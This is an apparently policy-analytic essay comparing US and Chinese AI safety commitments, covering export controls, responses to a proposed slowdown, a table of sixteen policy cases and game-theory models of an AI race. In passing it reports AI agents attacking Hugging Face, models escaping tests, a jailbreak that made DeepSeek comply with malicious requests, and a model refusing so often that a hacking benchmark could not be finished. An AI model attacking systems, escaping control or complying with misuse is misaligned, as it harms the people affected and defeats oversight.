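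SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers could not finish the hacking benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But Claude is a demanding standard, as its developer, Anthropic, came first in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies in six areas. The three companies that failed were China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral, which came last. The index concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". American safeguards can also fail badly, as the GAO's tests of four leading chatbots showed.

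Neither Concordia's count nor SemiAnalysis' has a published American equivalent. Leading American companies do publish safety reports for some major launches. A former State Department official argued in Just Security that American developers test rigorously and publish extensively while Chinese developers "do neither". That is an overstatement, since Concordia found that half of the leading Chinese developers had published something. The Just Security article also explains why the evidence is uneven. Until 2026, Britain's institute published evaluations only of American systems, and CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government.

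The leading American companies probably have better safeguards against misuse than their Chinese counterparts, and they tell the public more. But the claim that China is uniquely insincere is about governments. Colville observes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' attacks in 2026 "despite weak legal oversight". The federal government can't take much credit for disclosures it did not require. If company conduct is weak evidence about Beijing's sincerity, it is also weak evidence about Washington's.

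Beijing is more directly responsible for some of the Chinese secrecy. Colville reports that Z.ai took down a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

Comparing the governments' own records is harder because the US government has changed what it promises. If the gap between words and practice has been wider in China since 2025, part of the reason may be that Trump withdrew Biden's commitments, which left the United States with fewer promises to break. Neither government now has a binding national rule on models that escape control. China's gap is arguably wider because it says more often, and to more audiences, that it wants safe frontier models, but nobody has shown that the difference is large enough to set China apart.

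### Whether insincerity is the best explanation

The claim that Beijing does not actually have the goal it states is the weakest of the four premises, because it is about what leaders want, while almost all the evidence for it is about what companies and officials did.

Colville's most direct evidence of motive is a commentary published with version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework in 2025. According to the commentary, the framework would help "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so lay a foundation for Chinese AI to expand abroad. He also notes that the State Council's 2017 AI plan put China's international standing first among AI's benefits, ahead of security and growth. He suspects that a reassuring image abroad may serve the government's wider AI aims in ways that work against safety.

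The commentary does show a commercial motive, but that is compatible with sincere concern about safety. An airline that advertises its safety record to sell tickets can also care about preventing crashes. Expert commentary also tied the same framework to human survival. American officials mix their motives just as openly. Lutnick said that CAISI's work on standards and security would ensure "continued U.S. leadership in AI". If such statements proved that safety was a pretext, they would prove it of both governments.

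Lack of money explains part of China's shortfall. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that the main bottleneck in Chinese AI safety is "not ideological but material". Independent safety research has almost no funding there. Graduates who worry about AI risk can work on it full-time only in a few posts and an underfunded doctoral track. China has more than 500 billionaires, but its charity law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and the rules make independent organisations hard to fund.

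This is a good explanation for the shortage of outside researchers and testers, but it does little to excuse Alibaba or Tencent, which can afford to test their models, or the Cyberspace Administration, which has enough staff to process two filings a day. The Chinese government also helped cause the shortage by choosing to keep private charity under its supervision.

Late development explains some of the rest. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, and a company that is behind has had less reason to build elaborate tests for dangers its models could not yet pose. Practice seems to be improving. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in the autumn of 2026 that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages and that ByteDance had a new safety department. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention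 to AI safety* reported that Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, found version 4.1 of DeepSeek's model substantially safer than its predecessors and close to leading closed models in several areas. Global Times is a Party newspaper, so a foreign tester should confirm that result before anyone relies on it.

Being behind American developers does not fully excuse Chinese developers' gaps in safety work. The trick that worked on DeepSeek was three years old, and any competent developer could have tested for it. The lag is also getting short, which leaves little time to put off safety work. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as an American model from four months earlier.

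Colville adds that local officials have often ignored safety rules to meet Beijing's economic targets, as they did with environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s. He expects the State Council's AI adoption targets to have the same effect. He may well be right, but this is an argument about weak control over local government. A central government that wrote its environmental rules in good faith would have met the same resistance.

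A better argument for insincerity is that Beijing can get AI companies to restrict their models when it tries. As of late 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 was the most heavily censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested, and it was the same model that complied with 94% of malicious requests. The two tests measured different things, but the contrast fits the Chinese rules, which are strict about political content and barely address dangerous abilities. Lack of money or experience can't fully explain the weak protection against misuse, since DeepSeek evidently managed to restrict its model on the subjects officials cared about most. Beijing clearly ranks political control above protection against misuse, but it could still sincerely want both. Colville's own forecast, "China first, not safety first", describes a government that puts safety below other goals, which it could do without lying.

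Events since his reply have weakened the accusation of pretence. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of export controls, with AI as the main target. They also required companies to register such exports immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft would ban the export of AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure. By November Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models, and Alibaba had introduced its latest Qwen model without releasing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Colville had written in 2025 that Xi's support for open-source AI made a reversal impossible, but this was at least a partial reversal.

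The draft is not good evidence of sincerity either, because a government that cared nothing for foreigners' safety might still want to keep its best hacking tools at home. Charles Li of TeamT5, a firm that tracks hacking in the Asia-Pacific region, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets.

The strongest remaining evidence for insincerity is that China still has no specific duty to report when a model escapes a test, although such a duty would hardly set it back in the AI race. A general rule from 2025 requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, and that might cover some escapes. Washington has not created a duty to report escapes either.

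## What each government did when safety and competition conflicted

The main rival to the claim that China is uniquely insincere is that both powers subordinate safety to competition. On this view, each government lets a safety goal give way whenever it conflicts with a competitive one, even if it sincerely holds the safety goal. China's adoption targets and Trump's talk of winning don't prove this, because a government can build fast and still accept the safety measures that slow it down. A case supports the claim only if it meets three conditions:

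- The goals conflicted. The government could have taken a step towards safety that would have cost it speed, sales or ground against a rival.
- Safety gave way. Officials dropped, weakened or refused the step.
- Competition was the reason.

The last condition is the hardest to establish. The best evidence is what an official said when making the decision, followed by accounts from people involved. Inference from timing is weaker. Officials may also refuse a safety measure because they lack the legal power, dislike regulation on principle, or don't believe in the danger, in which case they don't see themselves as sacrificing safety.

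One clear case of a government choosing safety despite a real competitive disadvantage would refute the claim that governments put competition first whenever the two conflict. Testing the weaker claim that they usually do requires a count of cases.

### The proposal to slow down

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies said that safety might require slower development. Mainstream Chinese media gave this some coverage, but Beijing made no official statements in response, according to *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a Carnegie Endowment article by Zhuang and Matt Sheehan (2026).

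On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two main reasons were that companies were increasingly using AI to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents could hijack large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

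Amodei did not ask for a halt. He proposed that:

1. frontier companies give outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that they can check training as well as finished models;
2. companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult;
3. democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

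He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. He wanted to keep restrictions on advanced chips and crack down on unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of another developer's model.

### Washington's answer

Trump responded the next day by likening AI's critics to "very negative forces" who raised scenarios that would not happen. Asked about a slowdown or tighter regulation, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a Global Times article that cites Reuters. On 14 September he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (The Korea Times, 2026).

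Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was milder, saying that laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that it was important to stay ahead of China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge, although Amodei had not proposed one.

Earlier in the month of Xi's visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Neither government committed to slowing anything, and after the summit Trump said he still intended to outpace China, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026).

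The US president refused an AI slowdown and gave the lead over China as his reason, which makes this a well-documented case of competition taking priority over safety. But he also said the feared scenarios would not happen. If he believes that, he might have refused even without a rival.

He signed the White House Accord with six companies two weeks after those remarks, which suggests he did not dismiss the risk entirely. The companies agreed to use outside auditors, an idea close to Amodei's first step, but not to limit their pace. The administration was willing to back checks that would slow the companies only a little, but refused the part of the plan that would have slowed them a lot.

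### Beijing's answer

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed the essay as "fearmongering", and the *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook". Chinese experts quoted by Qi argued that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were both trying to contain China.

Zhuang and Sheehan found that the official pushback was overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talked about China, and touched only lightly on slowing down. They found scepticism rather than rejection among Chinese technology and policy experts more widely, with some doubting Amodei's motives and others doubting that his plan could work. In private conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in pacing as one response. Outsiders can't check those conversations, but they suggest that the ministry's reply doesn't represent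 all Chinese opinion.

Amodei's proposal was also a poor test of Beijing's priorities. China would have had to accept continued chip restrictions and then negotiate from a weaker position. Even a Chinese government that was very afraid of runaway AI might have refused those terms. An offer to slow both countries' developers, with no chip restrictions attached, would be a better test.

Beijing might well turn down that offer too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution wrote that Chinese companies think runaway self-improvement is still a long way off, partly because they are short of computing power, and that policymakers seem to agree. In *China is scared of AI* (2026), he asked why policymakers would accept a slowdown if they saw no imminent crisis, especially when Chinese companies were trying to catch up.

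Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong in December that development was "paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which Amodei also fears. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, but also called for mandatory incident reporting. Neither man speaks for the government, so its reasons for not slowing down can only be inferred.

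### Would slowing down have cost America its lead?

David Sacks, when he was Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges that assumption. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They learn from American models' output, published research and methods that American companies have already proven. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to do AI research, would shrink the American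 lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

These estimates depend on guesses about how much Chinese developers gain by following American ones. Delaying a release also doesn't protect against a model that escapes while its developer is using it internally. But if ChinaTalk is roughly right, Washington could have had more safety with only a modest loss of competitiveness. Officials would still have subordinated safety, since they believed it conflicted with competition and acted on that belief. Their decision would also be worse on adequacy, because they may have given up protection for very little.

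### Chips the United States restricts and chips it sells

The Commerce Department introduced broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. The stated purpose was to keep China from using the technology to modernise its military, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 partly because it feared misuse, including sophisticated cyber attacks and human rights violations by malicious actors, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). The rule divided the world into three tiers with different access to chips and controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying the rule would stifle innovation and damage relations with other countries.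 The Commerce Department kept its controls on China, however, and warned that training models for Chinese companies could support weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

Trump then began to allow more chip sales to China. In April 2025 his administration had required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, made for the Chinese market. He reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. openDemocracy quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick describing the exports as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

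On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. Trump said the arrangement would protect national security and benefit American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. The Commerce Department formalized the change in January 2026 by agreeing to review such exports case by case.

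Trump excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from the H200 deal, but his position on them has changed. In August 2025 he said he might allow a Blackwell with 30% to 50% less performance. That November he said the most advanced chips were only for the United States. When he met Xi in Shenzhen a year later, he again seemed keen to separate the most advanced chips from less advanced ones that American companies could keep selling, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

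### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Under the rule of 16 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or another listed country, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, and data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

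The department also required licences for the best chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Recipients based in the United States are exempt if they report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Officials will consider applications under the rule on data centres case by case, so the rule is not a ban, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes.

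The timing suggests several motives. Trump was setting off to meet Xi, and he often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before such meetings, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). The Commerce Department was also under pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule's drafting, so it doesn't reflect only the department's priorities.

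### Are the controls a safety measure?

Export controls could reduce risk by keeping computing power from armies or criminals who would misuse it, and by preserving a lead that gives American developers time to be careful. Amodei relies on the second argument when he says that America can slow down only as much as its lead allows. But the lead reduces risk only if somebody uses that time for safety, and Trump refused to slow down. Until Washington is willing to give up some of its lead, the lead is mainly a competitive advantage.

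The terms of the November rule also suggest that preventing loss of control was not its main purpose. Whether a supplier needs a licence depends mostly on who rents the chips. The main exception based on use is for "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops. A Chinese company would face the same requirement whether it tested its models thoroughly or not at all.

The size of the limit supports the same conclusion. At full speed, 750 H200s would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for Biden's reporting rule. The limit therefore applies to data centres far smaller than frontier training requires, though a low limit also makes it harder to split a large training run among many small data centres.

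The export controls may even increase risk by encouraging the spread of open models, whose safeguards users can remove. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers copied public repositories of language-model software to work on them. Around major American policy events, including export controls, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per repository for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for projects linked to the United States. They argue that restrictions make open models, which companies can run and modify locally, more valuable to China.

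This is an association, and other factors may explain part of it. China was already promoting open-source software, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only weeks after the October 2022 controls. The number of software copies also measures developers' interest, not how dangerous the software is.

The chip export controls are best described as a security and competition policy that may also improve safety, so the chip cases are weak evidence about whether the United States subordinated safety to competition. Trump gave up some control for revenue and market share when he allowed H200 sales, and he risked revenue to gain control in November. Neither decision clearly sacrificed AI safety to competition, because each traded one American advantage for another.

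### Beijing's charge that safety is a pretext

Beijing has long objected to American technology controls. In February 2025, after Vance's speech in Paris, the foreign ministry said it opposed stretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology, according to Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu*. In September 2026 the *Global Times* said Amodei's essay was "packed with containment provisions". China's government says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could keep China from catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

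Washington mostly states its competitive reason openly rather than hiding it behind a pretext. The Commerce Department said the November rule would protect "sensitive American technology", and did not claim that it would prevent AI from escaping human control. The H200 sales are also hard to reconcile with a policy aimed only at containment.

The charge fits Amodei slightly better, because he called for both safety and restrictions on competitors. But he was open about that too. In December 2025 his colleague Tarun Chhabra told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). Anthropic gains commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, so Beijing has reason to discount its advice, though China's interest in obtaining the chips is equally obvious.

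### Sixteen cases

The table applies the test to the two cases above and to others from the American and Chinese records. "Documented" means officials gave the reason, in a statement or in the measure. "Reported" means the reason comes from press accounts or company executives. "Partly" means the safety measure survived in a weaker form, or the government only threatened it.

| Case | What happened | Evidence of the reason | Did safety give way to competition? |
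|---|---|---|---|
| US: Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Revoked, with its duty to report | Documented: Trump called such policies barriers and sought dominance | Yes |
| US: AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Not enforced; controls on China kept | Documented: innovation and foreign relations | Partly |
| US: Affiliates Rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms, November 2025 | Suspended for a year | Documented: followed trade talks with China | Unclear |
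| US: H200 sales to China, December 2025 | Allowed for approved customers | Documented: revenue and jobs | Unclear |
| US: order against state AI laws, December 2025 | State laws threatened but still in force | Documented: compliance costs and American leadership | Partly |
| US: draft order on model review, May 2026 | Called off, then signed in a weaker form in June | Documented: lead over China | Partly |
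| US: access to Anthropic's newest models, June 2026 | Suspended for 18 days | Reported: security fears, perhaps also a dispute with the company | No |
| US: release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Limited to selected customers until 9 July | Reported: security concerns | No |
| US: call for a slowdown, September 2026 | Refused | Documented: lead over China, though Trump also doubted the risk | Yes |
| US: overseas data centres, November 2026 | Controls tightened at a cost to chip sellers | Documented: prevent evasion; also holds back a rival | Unclear |
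| China: generative AI measures, 2023 | Draft eased, but the final rules still bind | Inferred from the changes and the economic agencies that signed | Partly |
| China: rules on chatbot content, since 2023 | Imposed at a cost to companies | Documented: social and political control | No |
| China: general AI law, 2025 | Left out of the legislative plan | Inferred; drafting may simply have been difficult | Unclear |
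| China: companion chatbots, July 2026 | Restricted at a cost to companies | Documented: protection of users | No |
| China: call for a slowdown, September 2026 | Not taken up | Inferred; officials mostly attacked the passages on China | Unclear |
| China: draft export controls on AI, October 2026 | Proposed at some cost to open models | Inferred; Beijing may be guarding a strategic asset | Unclear |

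According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025), the suspended rule had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on certain American blacklists.

### How well the cases fit

Six of the 16 cases at least partly fit the claim that safety gives way when it conflicts with competition, four count against it, and six are unclear. The strict version, that safety always gives way, looks false for both governments, at least if controlling dangerous or unwanted uses of AI counts as safety.

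The weaker version is fairly well supported for the United States. Five of the six cases that fit are American, and officials documented a competitive or economic reason in all five. The sixth is China's easing of the 2023 measures, where the motive is inferred. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) offers some support for that inference, because it found that the balance between control and growth in Chinese policy has moved with the country's view of its own technological and economic position. But one partial case is not enough to show that Beijing usually puts competition first.

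China's two counterexamples also concern what chatbots say and how they affect users. They show that Beijing will burden its companies when it cares enough about a risk. No public Chinese case directly tests what Beijing would do if a binding rule on loss of control threatened to slow its best developers.

The American counterexamples are closer to frontier safety, but they were brief and each affected only one company. The Trump administration rejected measures that would have placed a lasting duty on the whole industry, such as Biden's reporting rule or a limit on the pace of AI development. The US government seems most willing to put safety ahead of competition when it gives up little by doing so or when the measure also serves another purpose.

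### What the table could miss

Selecting visible conflicts probably biases the result, though not all in one direction. Reporters cover arguments over a cancelled order, but a regulator who quietly persuades a company to delay a model may leave no trace. Missing such cases would make safety look weaker than it is, especially in China. Safety would look stronger than it is if officials dropped ideas for safety rules to protect competitiveness before anyone outside heard of them. For example, nobody outside government knows whether officials in either capital considered a duty to report escaped models and rejected it for competitive reasons.

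American motives are also better documented than Chinese ones, so the gap between five American cases and one Chinese case does not show how much more the United States puts other goals ahead of safety.

The count also depends on how one divides the cases. Four rows concern American export controls. Without them, five of the remaining 12 cases fit the claim at least partly, four count against it and three are unclear, so the overall result changes little. Treating the two American actions of June 2026 as one episode would make the counterexamples look rarer.

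A fairer sample would start from decisions that governments face regularly, whether or not anyone argues about them, such as the release of each leading model. Researchers could list every release over a year, ask whether officials had seen test results, and record any delay and the reason for it. The American list would already include at least two releases that officials delayed or narrowed in 2026. Researchers could not yet compile a reliable list for China, because the government does not publish its reasons for accepting or delaying individual models.

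## Whether rivalry explains both gaps

Trump has often cited America's lead over China as his reason for refusing safety measures, and Chinese policy advisers warn that falling behind is itself a danger. Fear of the other country may explain why both governments do less about AI safety than their words suggest. But lobbying, the need for economic growth and a dislike of regulation can also discourage governments from acting, whatever their rivals do, and these influences differ between the two countries.

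### Three assumptions behind deregulation

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, makes the fullest case for a shared cause. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. When rivals all act on it, he argues, each becomes more exposed to a dangerous technology and none gains lasting security, a result he calls mutually assured deregulation. In his view the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

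1. A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow companies enough to matter in the race.
3. Reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri cites figures from Stanford University against the first assumption. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Yet private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and only $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. Abiri says the lead shrank because costs fall quickly, companies publish their models, and researchers take what they know to new employers. For example, training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later.

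Measurements from 2026 suggest a larger lead than 1.7% implies. CAISI's and ChinaTalk's estimates range from six to eight months, and Sheehan (2026) wrote in June, in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, that American companies had regained some of their advantage over the past year. Months and percentages can't be compared directly, so these estimates don't show how much the lead has grown. Still, six to eight months is a short lead to gain in exchange for permanently removing safety rules.

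The stronger objection to Abiri is that even a small lead could grow in the future. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect AI systems to take over most AI research. The leader's better models could then build better successors faster. Abiri's figures come from a period when people did most of that research, so they cannot rule this out. A government might also race simply because it is afraid of being left behind, and evidence that leads are brief would do little to reassure it.

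On the second assumption, Abiri argues that well-designed rules can speed companies up. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, and those firms received authorisation 40% faster than usual. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These examples show that a regulator with enough staff and clear deadlines can work faster. They don't show that companies move faster with a review than without one.

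Abiri's best example from AI partly counts against his argument. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for roughly six months while they completed its security assessment. The delay shows, as Abiri argues, that Chinese AI is no "wild west". But it also means that a rule delayed a leading company by about as long as the American lead in 2026.

Abiri answers the third assumption by arguing that dangerous abilities spread, so a country that races without safeguards soon faces adversaries with the same abilities. He expects cyber attacks and disinformation first, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody controls. His argument is convincing about loss of control, since an accident in an American laboratory could easily hurt Americans first, but it is less convincing about misuse. If a terrorist can download a Chinese model without safeguards, strict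 rules for American models offer Americans little protection. Each country's safety partly depends on the other's rules, so even a government that accepted Abiri's argument would have to consider what its rival will do.

### How far Beijing fits

Abiri sees a "comparable, though not identical" dynamic in Beijing. He cites Xi, who told the Politburo in 2018 that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and China's ambassador to the United Nations, who in July 2023 accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. Regulators eased the draft rules on generative AI that same month. Abiri also cites Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

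He acknowledges two differences from the American case. China's easing was narrower, because it spared companies some procedures but kept the political controls. The evidence about Beijing's motives is also more circumstantial, because it deliberates in private. Chinese leaders' statements show that they see AI as a contest, but they don't say that regulators eased the rules to win it.

Abiri also describes the same Chinese rules as heavy when he is answering Americans who think China regulates nothing, and as pared back when he is describing Beijing's part in the race. Both can be true, since the rules lost some requirements but remained heavy. But in that case Beijing gave up much less regulation than Washington did.

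### Two versions of the race

A simple model shows when rivalry would make even a sincere government race. Suppose each government must either restrain its developers or race. The payoffs below are illustrative, and each cell lists the American payoff first. In this version, a country does best when it races and the other holds back.

| Illustrative payoffs: winning is worth the danger | China restrains | China races |
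|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains its developers, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better by 1 in both cases. China faces the same choice in this prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both restrained their developers.

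In the next version, a country that races alone gains less because it may build something it cannot control.

| Illustrative payoffs: racing alone is too dangerous | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the best choice depends on what the other side does. Let p be the probability, in American eyes, that China will restrain its developers. The United States can then expect:

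- from restraint, 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p;
- from racing, 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p.

Restraint is better than racing when 4p is greater than 1 + 2p, or when p is above one half. If p is 0.7, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.4. If p is 0.3, restraint is worth 1.2 and racing 1.6.

Beliefs about Beijing's sincerity therefore matter only in the second version. If American officials became certain that China would keep a promise of restraint, they would still race in the first version, because 4 is better than 3, but they would hold back in the second. Even then, Beijing's word alone should not persuade them, because a government that plans to race also gains if its rival holds back (3 instead of 1). Officials would also need to see Beijing do something that a government planning to race would be unwilling to do.

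The first result assumes that the governments choose only once. If they choose repeatedly and can see what the other did, a government that races gains 1 now but may lose 2 in every later round, because its rival stops holding back. Restraint can then last, provided each side cares about the next round at least a third as much as the current one. But if the governments believe that the winner of the first round will dominate permanently, they expect no next round and lose one of the main reasons for restraint.

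Which version is closer to reality depends on what one expects advanced AI to do. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the winner to control its superintelligence and overpower everyone else, which fits the first version. Amadori and colleagues also describe an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect humanity to lose control no matter who builds the technology. A government that fully believed this would hold back even if its rival raced, because racing too could only make disaster more likely. The second version fits a government whose beliefs fall between these two doctrines.

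The two governments may see the race differently. Suppose Washington has the first set of payoffs and Beijing the second. Washington will race whatever Beijing does, so Beijing would get 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. If Beijing realises this, it races too. Rivalry would explain what both governments did, but only Washington would have raced if the other had held back.

### Whether there is a race

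Some scholars doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote him with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). They warn that if the United States provokes a race, it could lose, set off a war with China, or help to create an AI that escapes human control.

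They give two reasons to doubt that China is racing. China does not talk or act in public as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, and neither country has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The second reason has become weaker because Beijing proposed new export controls on AI in the same month, though these are still far from Cold War secrecy.

More evidence comes from Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is based largely on research its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. China's "AI Plus" plan, which sets the country's AI adoption targets, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. Beijing has also made no concerted effort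 to bring the country's computing power under central control, though a state project to build AGI would probably require that.

The "AI Plus" plan doesn't mention AGI, but that is weak evidence that China has no secret AGI project, because a government would be unlikely to announce one in a plan for hospitals and factories. Computing power is better evidence, since a project on that scale would be hard to hide. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money for it than their American rivals.

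Other writers are sure there is a race. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) compares it to the space race and notes that in 2017 Beijing set a goal of leading the world in AI innovation by 2030. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and another between the superpowers.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "race". The sceptics have a good case that Beijing is not racing to build superintelligence. But a government can compete hard for markets, chips and economic growth without that goal, and such competition is enough to make it lenient with its companies. The Trump administration's record doesn't fit a race to superintelligence very well either. Its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal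 World, 2025) reports that the administration also resumed sales of some Nvidia chips to China, which angered national security experts. Rendall and colleagues see the later H200 sales as a sign that Washington hasn't raced consistently.

Talk of a race may still help to start one. Trump's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, opens with a line about a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, was in Shanghai when it came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's account, but it shows how American rhetoric could widen China's gap. Actions can have the same effect. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American technology controls push China to seek leverage in places such as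 the Taiwan Strait.

The governments could also reduce the danger without slowing down. Rendall and colleagues argue that each state has a reason to give its safety research away, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

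### Lobbying in Washington

American technology companies have used China as an argument against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition could leave the country behind. Transformer gives several later examples:

- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz attacked a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. It said that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
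- In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements warning of an AI race with China, while its chief executive spoke out against a patchwork of state laws.
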